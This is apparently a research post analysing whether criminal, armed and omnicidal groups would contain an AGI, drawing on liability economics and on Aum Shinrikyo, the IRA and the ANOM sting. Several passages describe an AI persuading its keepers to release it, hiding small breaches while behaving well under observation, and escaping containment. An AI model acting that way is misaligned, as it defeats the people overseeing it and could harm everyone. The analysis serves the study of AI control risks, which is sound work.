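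Harsh punishment would deter a member who was thinking of letting the AI out for money or out of pity. It would be less effective against small mistakes, because a member who has skipped a check will hide it if the penalty is a beating. The AI may be the only other witness, and it would then have information about him that the leader lacks. Punishment works best when a group reserves it for deliberate breaches and lets people admit accidents safely, which takes more restraint than many violent groups have.

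Isolation probably makes a team easier to manipulate slowly and harder to manipulate quickly. A gang member would very likely dismiss a stranger's AI that asked to be released in the first hour. After the AI had done six months of useful work, and with nobody outside the group to talk to about it, the same member might agree to something he would once have refused. The evidence is thin because nobody has run a persuasion experiment on a closed criminal group.

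### The three groups

The fraud ring has the most suspicious members and the most people in contact with the AI. If ten members read its messages and each had a 10% chance of doing it a serious favour, the chance of at least one favour would be 65%. The ring can lower this chance by giving readers no power over the machine. Its members deceive people for a living, so they should recognise many of the tricks, but they may also be overconfident. Since the ring has to connect its system to the outside world anyway, an AI seeking that contact may have little reason to manipulate the members. It could instead manipulate the strangers it talks to, who don't know they are talking to an AI.

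The armed group can separate the people who talk to the system from those who make decisions about it. Its three or four operators could talk to the AI, while a commander who never reads the AI's words approves every new permission. The AI could then reach him only through people, who shorten and garble its arguments, and that should remove much of the advantage in volume that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The arrangement fails if the commander relies on one operator's account, or if he gets curious and questions the system himself. If the group uses the AI for ten years, it will probably have several commanders, and the arrangement could fail if just one of them is easier to persuade.

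The omnicidal cell is the easiest of the three to manipulate. Its five members have already agreed on an extreme conclusion and consult nobody else, so they come close to all thinking alike. A three-person rule would add little protection, and the engineer could probably open the box alone anyway.

The AI would also have an unusually good argument to use on the cell. The fraud ring would see an escaped system as a danger to its business, but the cell wants nearly everyone dead. An AI could claim to want the same and promise to achieve it sooner if the members let it out. They couldn't check the claim, and some might not think they needed to, since an AI that escaped and killed people for its own reasons would still be doing roughly what they wanted.

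## Why malicious groups would or would not pay for containment

Containment takes money and staff, and it slows the group's work. A group that could contain its AI might still decide to put its money and staff to other uses and work faster, so its motives matter as much as its skill.

### What a selfish group has to lose

A fraud ring has selfish reasons to keep control of its AI. If the system escapes, the ring loses its source of income and may attract the police. In the worst case, its members die along with everyone else. Byrnes lists this self-interest as one of three forces that together might lead everyone to choose safety over capability. The second is that safety requires little sacrifice. He left the third unspecified, as a placeholder for some law or agreement that other people would have to devise.

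No law or agreement will bind a criminal group that stays hidden, and safety requires a large sacrifice from any group that needs its AI online. Byrnes compares this sacrifice to a tax. Many people pay a small tax because evading it brings burdens of its own, such as hiring clever accountants or moving to a lawless place. A gang already bears most of those burdens because it hides from the law anyway. Nearly all of its motivation to contain its AI would therefore have to come from self-interest.

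### Harm that falls on other people

A selfish group counts only its own losses. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how people act when those losses are much smaller than the harm they could do. Lawyers call people judgment proof if they can't pay everything a court might order them to pay. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that would make him liable for $30,000, since he loses $30,000 either way. Shavell also imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage, because the company can't lose more than it has.

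In his model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, *L* is the harm an accident would do, and *y* is the party's assets. The best level of care for everyone together is the one that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*.

Suppose the law makes the party pay for any accident it causes, and the party cares only about its average loss. It then minimises

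*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*.

Because the party's assets (*y*) are smaller than the loss it could cause (*L*), each dollar spent on care saves the party less than it saves society as a whole, so the party spends too little. Shavell proves that a party with few enough assets takes no care. Above that point, care increases with assets.

Nobody is likely to sue a gang over an escaped AI, but the same reasoning applies if *y* is the group's stake, meaning everything its members themselves stand to lose, including the AI, their income, savings and freedom. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish a party that can't pay from one that can't be caught. A hidden gang is usually both. It will certainly lose the AI if it escapes, but will lose its savings and freedom only if somebody traces the escape back to it. Savings of $10 million with a 20% chance of seizure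 add only $2 million to the stake.

Most of the remedies that Shavell considers require a party that the authorities can find. A gang won't buy compulsory insurance or submit to safety inspections. The threat of prison can make people careful when they have too few assets for liability to deter them, but the gang's members already risk prison for fraud. Under negligence law, a company that took proper care owes nothing, but a gang's business remains a crime however carefully it contains its AI. Shavell's idea of extending liability to others who have assets and some control over the injurer is more promising. It could reach a firm that rents computers to the gang, provided the firm can tell who its customer is.

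### The fraud ring's accounts

Suppose, using invented figures, that the ring profits $10 million a year if it doesn't contain its AI and has a 10% chance each year of losing control of it. Containment would cut the profit to $5 million and the risk to 2%. The ring has $20 million of its own at stake.

| | Without containment | With containment |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit | $10 million | $5 million |
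| Yearly chance of losing control | 10% | 2% |
| Expected loss to the ring | $2 million | $0.4 million |
| Profit minus expected loss | $8 million | $4.6 million |

Containment saves the ring $1.6 million a year in expected losses and costs it $5 million in profit, so the ring doesn't contain its AI. The two sides balance when the stake, multiplied by the reduction in risk, equals the lost profit:

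$5 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.02) = $62.5 million.

The ring would need to have just over three times as much at stake for containment to pay for itself. If an escape would do $1 billion of harm to strangers, containment would save them an expected $80 million a year, but none of that saving would go to the ring.

The ring could, however, pay for partial containment. If spending $100,000 a year on tripwires and a good off switch lowered the risk from 10% to 8%, it would cut expected losses by $400,000, so the spending would make sense even if the ring cared only about money. A selfish ring would probably buy several such measures and stop when the next one would slow its business.

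Containment hinders the armed group less, because much of its work can be done offline. The group also bears more of the harm if containment fails, because a runaway system that hurt its supporters would damage its cause. A group that depends on public support can lose much more than the money it holds. Shapiro (2013), in *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists*, points out that too much violence can hurt a terrorist group as badly as too little. This happened to Al Qaeda in Iraq in 2006, when the local population in Anbar Province turned against it.

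### A business that may not last

The ring's $20 million stake equals only two years of profit without containment. An escape could end the business permanently, so the actual stake depends on how long the members expect the business to last.

Suppose that losing control ends the business, that nothing else can end it, and that losing control does the ring no other harm. The uncontained ring then lasts ten years on average and earns $100 million in total. The contained ring lasts fifty years on average and earns $250 million, so patient members would choose containment.

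If there is also a 20% chance each year that the police, a rival or a quarrel ends the business, the uncontained ring earns about $36 million on average and the contained ring about $23 million. Protecting income in year thirty is worth little when the business probably won't last until year six. With these figures, containment stops paying for itself once the yearly chance of such an ending rises above about 6%.

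A gang that expects to last at most about four years, as LockBit did before police broke in, should assume a yearly risk of being shut down far above 6%. Police pressure can therefore make a surviving gang less careful with its AI, although shutting a gang down also ends its use of the AI.

### If members expect to die

The calculation changes if the members believe that losing control would kill them. Leaving the AI uncontained makes the ring $3.4 million a year better off, after expected financial losses. Divided equally among thirty members, that is about $113,000 each, in return for an extra 8% chance of dying every year. Anyone who values his own life at more than about $1.4 million should refuse. Members who took the danger seriously would probably pay for containment, even if they cared nothing for anyone else.

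But malicious groups may not take the danger of an escape seriously. If they think an escape has only a one in ten chance of killing them, the extra risk falls to 0.8% a year, and only someone who values their life at more than about $14 million should refuse to take it. Yampolskiy's list of people who might build malicious AI includes those who deny that AI is risky and might build it to prove their point, and they would see containment as a waste.

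The person who decides may also receive more than an equal share. A leader who takes half the gain gets $1.7 million for bearing the same 8% risk as everyone else. He should accept unless he values his life at more than about $21 million. Many people who would refuse such a risk at any price have presumably avoided this line of work.

Other groups also weaken the motive. Suppose that other people's systems already give everyone a 50% chance of dying this year. The ring's members then have a 45% chance of surviving the year if they don't contain their own AI, and a 49% chance if they do. Containment now raises their chance of survival by four percentage points instead of eight, at the same cost. If Byrnes is right that tens of thousands of actors could train such systems, a gang might well conclude that its own restraint would make little difference.

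### The most confident groups go ahead

No group knows the true risk, so each has to act on an estimate, and the groups that underestimate the risk are the most likely to proceed. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed a similar problem, in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. Each person estimates the step's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The chance that somebody takes a harmful step rises with the number of people, just as the chance of a containment failure rises with the number of uses.

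In the paper's main example, everyone is unbiased and wants what is best for all. Their errors in estimating the value of the step follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the step worthwhile. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty.

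Criminals don't want what is best for everyone, so the closer comparison is the winner's curse in economics. The winning bidder in an auction has usually made the highest estimate of the item's value, and so has often paid too much. In an auction and in the model by Bostrom and colleagues, everyone estimates the same value, but gangs would have different containers, some better than others, so the calculation doesn't apply to them exactly.

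The selection effect does apply to containment. Suppose a hundred groups have built containers of equal quality, all too poor to justify running an AGI even from the group's own point of view. If their errors are like those in the example, about sixteen groups will overrate their containers enough to go ahead. Every group that runs an AGI will therefore have overrated its container. If the containers were three standard deviations short of good enough, only about one group in 740 would make this mistake, but that would still be thirteen or fourteen groups in 10,000.

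A sensible bidder corrects for the winner's curse by bidding less than his estimate. A group could make a similar correction by asking what its container would be worth if every other group had looked at a similar one and decided against using it. Under certain further assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. Groups in hiding don't know how many others there are, so they can't tell how large a correction to make. The paper's other suggestions include sharing information, voting, and deferring to law or custom. Criminals would find most of these difficult or pointless, and all of them are meant for people who care about the common good.

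The effect is weaker if groups make the same mistakes. Groups that learned about containment from the same few published reports might all overrate it or all underrate it, and then adding more groups would change little. But even groups that judged the risk correctly could have accidents. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagines 500 people who each have a 1% chance per decade of pressing a doomsday button by mistake. There is a 99% chance that at least one of them presses it within a decade.

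### Secrecy and control over members

Leaders who decide to pay for containment still have to make their members carry it out, which requires records and messages that can expose a secret group. According to Shapiro, terrorist leaders have always had to choose between secrecy and control. Members of Italy's Red Brigades reported spending more time accounting for their activities than training or preparing attacks. One al Qaeda commander complained that an explosives expert hadn't handed in his receipts for a trip with his family. Al Qaeda in Iraq kept spreadsheets of salary payments to hundreds of fighters.

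Leaders put up with the danger because their members often want different things than they do. *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro, 2008) gives several reasons. People who are good at violence tend to want more of it than the leaders find useful. Members in hiding don't know what the leaders know about the political effects of an attack. Long isolation also leads some cells to value action for its own sake. By analogy, a programmer recruited for his skill with AI may want to let the system do more than his commander would allow, and he may come to care more about what it can do than about what the group needs.

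AI makes the problem worse in one respect. The leaders Shapiro describes know more than their members about which actions will help the cause, but struggle to pass this on safely. With an AI, the operators would know more than the leaders, because they would see its odd answers and the skipped checks. They would also have reasons to keep quiet about both. Leaders would have to demand more reports or trust people they couldn't check.

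Punishing members who break the rules is also difficult. David Ervine, a former bomb maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force in Northern Ireland, told Shapiro that the leadership had let some "very heinous and counterproductive activities" go unpunished because it needed to keep its men's loyalty. Ervine had an interest in making the leaders look moderate. But an armed group with only three or four people able to run its AI would be in a similar position if one of them broke the rules, because it would struggle without him.

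Containment could also expose the ring. Suppose the logs and approvals it requires raise the yearly chance of arrest by three percentage points, and arrest would cost the ring its whole $20 million stake. That adds an expected loss of $600,000 a year, which reduces containment's yearly savings from $1.6 million to $1 million. The break-even stake rises from $62.5 million to $100 million.

The evidence that secrecy and control conflict is fairly good. Shapiro's book draws on 108 memoirs by members of 40 groups, according to a review by Marone (2014), and former terrorists are more likely to leave out quarrels and paperwork than to exaggerate them. But Marone also points to an exception. Between 1976 and 1979 the Provisional IRA reorganised its military operations into cells, set up an internal security squad and trained members to resist interrogation. It became more secure and more efficient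 without losing much control. Shapiro regards such innovations as rare, while Marone asks whether the tradeoff between secrecy and control is less rigid than Shapiro claims.

The tradeoff between control and secrecy may well be less rigid for containment. The leaders in Shapiro's examples were trying to direct people spread across cities or countries, often through messages that the authorities could intercept. Three operators and a commander in one building can talk face to face and keep their logs on the offline machine. Police could still use those logs as evidence after a raid, but the logs wouldn't help them find the group. The fraud ring has more reason to worry about being discovered, because its thirty members work online.

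### Whether an omnicidal group wants control

Most violent groups can't achieve their goals if humanity dies out. Torres observes that the Irish Republican Army couldn't have reclaimed Northern Ireland by killing everyone, and that the Islamic State couldn't rule the Middle East that way. These groups therefore have the same reason as everyone else to fear a runaway AI.

Shavell's electricity company ignores most of the harm it might do to other people, whereas the omnicidal cell counts that harm as success. The threat of prison doesn't deter people who expect to die, and appealing to their future won't persuade them if they don't want to survive.

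The cell may still want to control the AI until its attack. An early escape could alert the world, lead the police to the members and destroy their only tool before they had used it. Because the cell has no yearly profit to protect and no use for leftover money, it would have less reason than the ring to economise on containment, although it would also have much less to spend.

A group that wants to kill everyone would want containment if its project were more likely to succeed with the AI under control than an escaped AI would be to kill everyone anyway. This assumes that containment doesn't slow the project or make it less likely to succeed.

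Suppose the cell has a 20% chance of success if its AI does not escape early and a 5% chance if it does. If containment cuts the chance of an early escape from 30% to 5%, the cell's total chance of success rises from 15.5% to about 19%. But if containment also made the AI less useful, reducing the 20% to 15%, the total would be only 14.5%, and the cell would do better without containment. The cell would also have no reason to contain the AI if the chance of success after an escape were high enough. Members would therefore have very little reason to contain their AGI if they shared Byrnes's view of what an unaligned one would do, and more reason if they thought he exaggerated.

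### Why a runaway system might not serve its aim

The members can't assume that an escaped AI would do their work for them, because they don't know what it would want. The agent that escaped from OpenAI's training run in September 2026, for example, asked a chatbot for the capital of France. An escaped AI might protect people because it needed them to run power stations and factories for many years. It might see the cell's project as a threat and stop it. It might also be too weak to do much before somebody shut it down.

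Omnicidal people also want different things. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against modern technology, had the second aim. He wanted civilisation to collapse but didn't want humanity to die out. A machine that took over the world's industry would have been nearly the opposite of what he wanted.

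The motives in the table come from Torres's 2016 article, and the last column is inference.

| Motive | What the person wants | How a runaway AI could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative utilitarianism, the view that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering | Nobody left to suffer | It might keep people alive in misery, or create new beings that suffer |
| Extreme environmentalism | A living planet without people | It might ruin the planet for its own purposes |
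| Apocalyptic religion | The end of the world as the faith describes it | It might bring about quite a different end |
| The wish to kill as many people as possible before dying | A very large number of deaths | It might kill nobody |

Torres argues that a negative utilitarian would prefer a weapon very likely to kill everyone over one likely to leave more people suffering. Such a person would therefore have a strong reason to want a reliable tool, and an AI with unknown goals isn't one. Someone who only wants as many deaths as possible has the weakest reason to insist on control, because almost any disaster would be a partial success.

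Some people might threaten the world without wanting to destroy it. *The map of agents which may create x-risks* adds blackmailers with a doomsday weapon to Torres's list. They would need control more than anyone, since nobody has a reason to pay a blackmailer who can't hold the weapon back. Outsiders might struggle to tell them from an omnicidal cell, but they would have strong reason to spend heavily on containment.

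### How rare such people are

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing and governing itself. This could happen, for example, if mass destruction became easy. An essay in Aeon argues that some fraction of people, which it calls the "apocalyptic residual", would always choose to cause such destruction, for reasons such as ideological hatred or nihilism. The essay leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

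*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post replying to Bostrom, is sceptical of frequent warnings that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, poison, germs or computers. It reports having seen no data series that shows such a trend for any of them, and raises the concern that planning around extreme cases leads to bad policy.

Other sceptics doubt that many such people exist. *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, a forum post, suggests that the sort of person who becomes a mass shooter might use AGI to cause suffering on a far greater scale, and might get ahead of careful developers by skipping safety tests. It estimates a one-in-eight chance that a malicious person seizes control of the world if AI advances very suddenly, but it gets that figure by multiplying three guesses of one half.

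One commenter replied that anyone who wanted to cause as much suffering as possible would already have far more effective options than a mass shooting. Since nobody seems to use them, such people probably don't exist. Another commenter cited research on mass shooters, who almost always have a violent and traumatic past, a short-term crisis and easy access to guns. Hardly any of them have an abstract wish to harm humanity.

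The post's author answered that one person among eight billion might be enough, and that history can't settle the matter because for almost all of it no single person has had the means to cause destruction on a world scale. This reply shows only that people who would cause such destruction could exist, and the commenters' evidence suggests that most killers wouldn't cause it. Rarity reduces the danger, but perhaps by less than one would hope. If each of a thousand people had a 1% chance of succeeding, halving their number would still leave more than a 99% chance that somebody succeeded.

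A group of five people who want to kill everyone is much less likely than a lone individual with the same aim. If one adult in a million wanted this, a city of five million adults would contain five such people. They would have to find one another without approaching an informer or someone who was merely curious, and at least one of them would have to be a gifted engineer. But someone acting alone would have nobody to help monitor the system, and nobody to object if he decided to release it.

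## How violent and criminal groups have handled dangerous or untrusted technology

At least one group that wanted mass death attracted engineers and scientists. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese sect whose members deferred completely to their founder, Shoko Asahara. It grew out of a yoga studio he opened in Tokyo in the 1980s. He first promised to avert the end of the world, then taught that only his followers would survive it, and finally decided to bring it about. In March 1995, five of the sect's leaders released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Japan's Ministry of Justice counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured.

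Aum's members worked with poisons that could kill them, and unlike the omnicidal cell, they expected to outlive everyone else. If groups take precautions when they would suffer the harm themselves, we would expect Aum to have been careful.

### Aum's money and scientists

The fullest account of the weapons programme is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute. They interviewed former members, some of them on death row, and published a revised edition, *オウム真理教* (2012), after further interviews.

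Aum had plenty of money. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Teaching material from the University of Pittsburgh cites an estimate that the sect was worth about $1.5 billion.

The group also had educated members. The six leaders most involved in the programme included a physicist, a telecommunications engineer, a physician and a chemist with a master's degree. About a hundred members helped to build and run the main chemical plant. But the man in charge of biological weapons had trained in a related field and had little practical experience. Most of the educated recruits were young, and at a lawful employer they would have worked under experienced people.

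### Accidents that changed little

Danzig and colleagues found that the sect did not give up despite repeated accidents in both its chemical and biological programmes. Members had some protective equipment and medical treatment, but these were poorly planned, and there were many dangerous exposures. One man slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned.

Some of these accidents probably encouraged carelessness. According to Bleek, several members inhaled material from the biological programme and reported no ill effects, most likely because the sect had never obtained anything dangerous. A group whose first AI escaped but was too weak to do harm might become careless in the same way.

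Accidents also exposed the sect to outsiders. In 1993, neighbours of one of its buildings complained of a foul smell, and the police took samples. Aum immediately stopped its work there and dismantled the equipment. It was lucky that nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack.

The worst accident came on 9 July 1994, when toxic liquid escaped inside and outside the chemical plant. Members had built the plant in a hurry and done some of the work badly. One of the leaders tried and failed to recruit an experienced Russian engineer to fix it. Police found chemical traces outside the building. Press reports eventually made Asahara fear a raid, and the Ministry of Justice says he ordered the subway attack to prevent it.

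Aum eventually stopped running the plant in December 1994, five months after the leak, because the process was hazardous and poorly controlled, according to Danzig and colleagues. The sect reacted much faster to the police. It had dismantled its weapons facilities in 1990 because three arrests over a land purchase made it expect a search, and it did so again after the complaints about the smell. Fear of being caught changed where and when Aum worked, but never changed its decision to have such weapons.

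After failed attacks, the sect's members redesigned their equipment and tried again, and some of the later designs were better. They put that effort into hurting other people, while their own safety precautions remained haphazard.

### Rank, haste and silence

Asahara demanded weapons quickly, and his senior followers set production targets that nobody could meet. Danzig and colleagues blame this pressure for some of the accidents and failures. Followers regarded Asahara as a saviour and treated even baffling orders as the will of a god, and they risked torture if they disobeyed a superior.

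A member's rank depended largely on religious attainment, so the people in charge of technical work often did not understand it. The head of the biological programme owed his position mainly to his piety and his success at raising money, and he kept it despite repeated failures. The chemist, who ranked low, told the interviewers that in April 1994 he had protested against the adoption of a method he considered inferior, and that the head of the science department had scolded him severely. His account flatters him, but it is consistent with the study's other findings.

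Secrecy made Aum Shinrikyo's failures hard to understand. When an attack did nothing, the head of the biological programme blamed the equipment, others blamed his material, and no outsider could settle the argument. Leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). A small group whose AI behaved oddly could easily have the same argument, in which the person who built the containment system blames the person who wrote the AI's instructions.

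Even before Aum had any weapons, it silenced people who knew about accidents. In September 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a religious exercise. The sect was applying for legal status, so its leaders burned the body and told nobody. The dead man's friend had seen what happened, and when he tried to leave a few months later, they killed him. After that, anyone who wanted to report a mistake knew they might be killed for it.

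Toshihiro Ouchi, who took part in that murder, said at his trial that Asahara always gave crimes to several people at once. He said each person felt watched by the others and assumed somebody else would object if something was wrong. A defendant has a reason to spread the blame, but the same thing happens in lawful organisations. A rule that two members must approve every file leaving an AI's room could fail in the same way, because each may rely on the other to object.

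Much of this evidence comes from a few people, and 20 of the study's 25 listed interviews were with either the doctor or the chemist. Prison rules limited each visit to an hour and forbade recording. The second edition also corrected the first on how far the chemical plant had got. The evidence for the recurring accidents is stronger than the evidence for who overruled whom.

### The Provisional IRA, over decades

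Aum's weapons programme lasted about five years. The Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland, began in late 1969 and handled explosives for most of the next three decades. RAND's *Aptitude for Destruction* (2005) examined how terrorist organisations learn, and its companion volume compares five of them. The five include Aum and the IRA, according to the National Institute of Justice (2005), which paid for the research.

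According to The Independent, the IRA's own weapons killed around 120 of its members in premature explosions and accidental shootings over the 25 years of the conflict, or nearly five a year. Each accident was obvious to the survivors, and none destroyed the organisation.

The IRA probably learned something from so many deaths, but a total doesn't show whether accidents became rarer. That would take a year-by-year count, which the records make difficult. The best-known register of the dead, Malcolm Sutton's, is online at CAIN, an Ulster University archive. Sutton left out accidental shootings and found bomb deaths particularly difficult to classify. He lists an IRA man who died in February 1976, after a bomb went off early, as killed by the IRA. He gives the same label to members whom the IRA shot as informers, so anyone counting accidents has to check each entry. Any fall in accidents would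 also have to be compared with the number of bombs the IRA was making.

The evidence is better for another danger, arrest. Paul Gill and John Horgan studied 1,240 IRA members, and The Broken Elbow, a blog on Irish affairs, reproduces part of their work. In the early years, the IRA's leaders struggled to control its many new recruits, and local units often decided for themselves what to do. After the IRA moved to cells, which Gill and Horgan place between 1977 and 1980, it cared much less about the number of volunteers and much more about secrecy and discipline. Within a year, the authorities brought 465 fewer charges for paramilitary offences.

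Some of that fall may have other causes, such as fewer members or fewer attacks. But the IRA did accept a smaller membership to make its remaining members safer. It made this change more than seven years after it was founded, when the police and army had already arrested a great many of its members.

### ANOM and trust by reputation

Criminals also use technology that is not physically dangerous but can expose them to the police. From 2019 the FBI secretly ran ANOM, a company that sold encrypted messaging phones, and received a copy of every message its customers sent. The Department of Justice says criminals sold more than 12,000 of the devices and services to more than 300 criminal syndicates in over 100 countries. When the operation ended in June 2021, police made more than 500 arrests in two days. eucrim's *Trojan-Encrypted Device Reveals Criminal Activities* reports 800 arrests for the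 whole operation and more than $48 million seized.

The customers were willing to pay for security. A phone cost about $1,700 for six months in the United States, according to Courthouse News. The average syndicate had about 40 phones, which would cost about $136,000 a year at that price. An FBI agent told the reporters Corder, Perry and Spagat that the users were "upper-echelon, command-and-control" figures.

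Criminals chose ANOM phones because people they trusted recommended them. According to American University's account of the operation, the FBI recruited an employee of an earlier phone company that served criminals, used this person to front ANOM, and manipulated well-known criminals into making the phones popular. Sellers in this market routinely hack and discredit one another, so a customer who heard that ANOM was unsafe had reason to suspect that a competitor was behind the claim.

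Haste also helped the FBI. In March 2021 the police took down Sky ECC, a rival service, and many networks needed a replacement quickly. Security Magazine reports that some of them moved to ANOM, as the police had intended. According to the same article, the authorities closed AlphaBay, then the leading English-language market for illegal goods, in July 2017, and its users moved in large numbers to Hansa, another market, which the police were secretly running. That tactic had been public knowledge for almost four years when it worked again, on a larger scale, with ANOM.

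Users of the phones exchanged more than 27 million messages, over 2,000 for each device, and every delivery must have made the service look more reliable. But the messages would have arrived whether or not the FBI was reading them, so their delivery was no evidence of privacy. For the same reason, a contained AI's good work under observation is weak evidence of loyalty.

The official figures count only the groups that bought ANOM phones. Others may have examined a phone and rejected it, and nobody knows how many did. Still, three hundred groups made the mistake of buying them, which is a large number.

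### The conditions for learning

Frequent, visible and survivable accidents don't always make dangerous groups careful. Aum had such accidents and remained careless. The IRA's response to arrests fits the idea that groups learn caution this way, and so does the failure of ANOM's users to notice anything until the end.

| Danger | When members saw something go wrong | Could the group carry on? | Did protection improve? |
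|---|---|---|---|
| Aum's own poisons | Repeatedly | Yes | Very little |
| Arrest, for the IRA | Repeatedly | Yes | Yes, from 1977 |
| The IRA's own weapons | Repeatedly | Yes | Unclear from the totals |
| Surveillance through ANOM | Only when the police announced it | Some could | Not in time |

Those three conditions may be necessary, but they aren't enough. People who see an accident must also be able to report it, and somebody with authority must care enough to act. Asahara wanted results and punished doubt, while the IRA's leaders had reason to act because they couldn't fight for long if the police kept arresting their volunteers. Time matters too, since the IRA took longer to reorganise than Aum's whole weapons programme lasted, and Aum might have improved if it had lasted longer.

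Many of the failures in running an AI would meet these conditions. The AI might crash, delete a file, send a stranger nonsense or trip an alarm, and the operators would see what happened, repair it and carry on. A fraud ring running a thousand jobs a day would get plenty of practice and would probably become quite good at preventing such failures.

It would get far less practice with the failures that matter most. Let *q* be the share of containment failures that are beyond repair, and *v* the share of the others that the group notices. If both stay constant, the average number of failures that the group notices and survives before the first irreparable one is

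*v*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

These are its chances to learn. The figures below are invented.

| Failures beyond repair (*q*) | Other failures noticed (*v*) | Average chances to learn | Probability of having none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | All | 99 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | All | 9 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | 1.8 | 36% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 | 0.2 | 83% |

The IRA's position was at least as good as the first row's, since none of its roughly 120 fatal accidents destroyed it. An AI that can hide its intentions, the most dangerous kind, would push a group towards the last row, where the group has the fewest chances to learn. The AI would conceal small breaches, which lowers *v*, and avoid obvious ones until it had a chance to escape permanently, which raises *q*.

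A group could try to learn by running its own tests, such as having a member play a treacherous AI and seeing how far he gets. This would show how well its wiring and its people hold up, but only against tricks that the member can think of. The group could also study other people's failures. Criminals have a mixed record of doing so. They looked into how the police had broken LockBit, but ANOM's customers fell for much the same trick as Hansa's.

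### Where the comparisons break down

Chemists had worked safely with dangerous substances for generations, and Aum could have copied their precautions, so its accidents with poisons came largely from neglect. A group with a brain-like AGI might be careful and still fail, since nobody has written down a reliable way to handle one. In this respect, Aum's case makes containing an AGI look easier than it is.

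Aum also makes malicious groups look worse at handling dangerous technology than many of them are. Few have a leader whom members believe to be divine, and a fraud ring that wants money would probably listen to a programmer who said its AI was unsafe. Bleek warns against generalising from a single case, especially one this strange. Aum is the most similar known group to the omnicidal cell, but it had about 2,000 times as many members in Japan alone. The cell would have no hierarchy to distort its judgment, but it would also have hardly any of the money or technical help that Aum wasted.

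The IRA comparison fails because explosives don't learn from the people who handle them. When somebody corrects a dangerous habit in handling them, the correction keeps working, but an AI might find a way round it.

The police do adapt, however, and they plant informers who hide their aims. The IRA still became better at avoiding informers, which is the best historical reason to think that an armed group could learn to manage an AI with hidden goals. But an informer can usually betray only the people he knows, and an arrest often leads to a trial where some of the evidence comes out, so the members who are still free can work out what went wrong. An escaped AI might take everything at once and leave no such record. The IRA also needed more than seven years to reorganise, against opponents who improved at human speed. If Byrnes is right about how fast a brain-like AGI would improve, it wouldn't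 stay about as capable as its keepers for that long.

The FBI designed ANOM to secretly copy its customers' messages, whereas a group that trains its own AI has no supplier to deceive it and can read every number in the trained network. This advantage is limited because no known method of inspecting a large network reliably reveals its goals, but a competent engineer who took an ANOM phone apart might have discovered where the copies went. A group that starts from a leaked model is in a position closer to that of ANOM's customers, because it depends on whoever trained the model and whoever altered it afterwards.

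The customers also had less choice than a group deciding whether to use an AGI. A drug network has to communicate, and its members could only choose among services that none of them could check. A group can do without an AGI, as all such groups have until now. The armed group in particular could decline to use a system it didn't understand and keep planning its attacks as it always had.

ANOM's users learned that the police had been reading their messages, because the police wanted convictions and had to produce the messages in court. The operation led to about one arrest for every fifteen phones, so most users were still free and could choose their next phone more carefully. An AI that had deceived its operators would have no similar reason to tell them.

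## Whether the rest of the world should want such containment to work

The public benefited when criminals trusted phones that police were secretly monitoring. It is much less clear that the public would benefit if criminals trusted containment that failed, because the escaped AI might be more dangerous than the criminals.

### Four outcomes

A group that runs a contained AGI may end up in any of four situations, and can move from one to another.

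| Outcome | Who suffers | How far people can undo the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The group keeps control and uses the system for harm | The group's victims | Partly for stolen money, not at all for deaths |
| The container is so tight that the system does little | Mostly the group, which has wasted its money | Almost completely |
| The system gets out of control | Possibly anyone, including the group | Anything from completely to not at all |
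| The group abandons the system, or the authorities find it | Nobody, unless someone mishandles the machine | Completely, if the machine stays off and there are no copies |

If a group keeps control of its AI and commits crimes, it does the kind of harm that police, courts and banks already deal with. Banks can sometimes recover stolen money. Nobody can undo a killing, but police can still catch the killers before they kill again. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden AI takeover, because misuse depends on what people want, what they have access to and who is watching them.

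An escape could be anything from a nuisance to the end of human control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the term "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. By that standard, the laboratory incidents of 2026 probably wouldn't count. In the worst cases that people could still reverse, Gruetzemacher expects governments to shut down power supplies and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse, so the response itself would also kill people.

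Getting rid of the original machine may not be enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that other people and systems may already have acted on what an AI produced. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), it is fairly simple to shut down AI that runs only in data centres, but much harder once it has spread to personal computers. If Byrnes is right that an AGI could run on a gaming PC, it could spread to millions of them.

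### Crimes compared with escapes

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a tradeoff between misalignment and misuse. Methods that make an AGI more obedient reduce the chance that it takes over, but also make it more useful to people with bad aims. They write that even if every alignment method increased misuse, the methods might still be worth using, depending on how much each risk changed.

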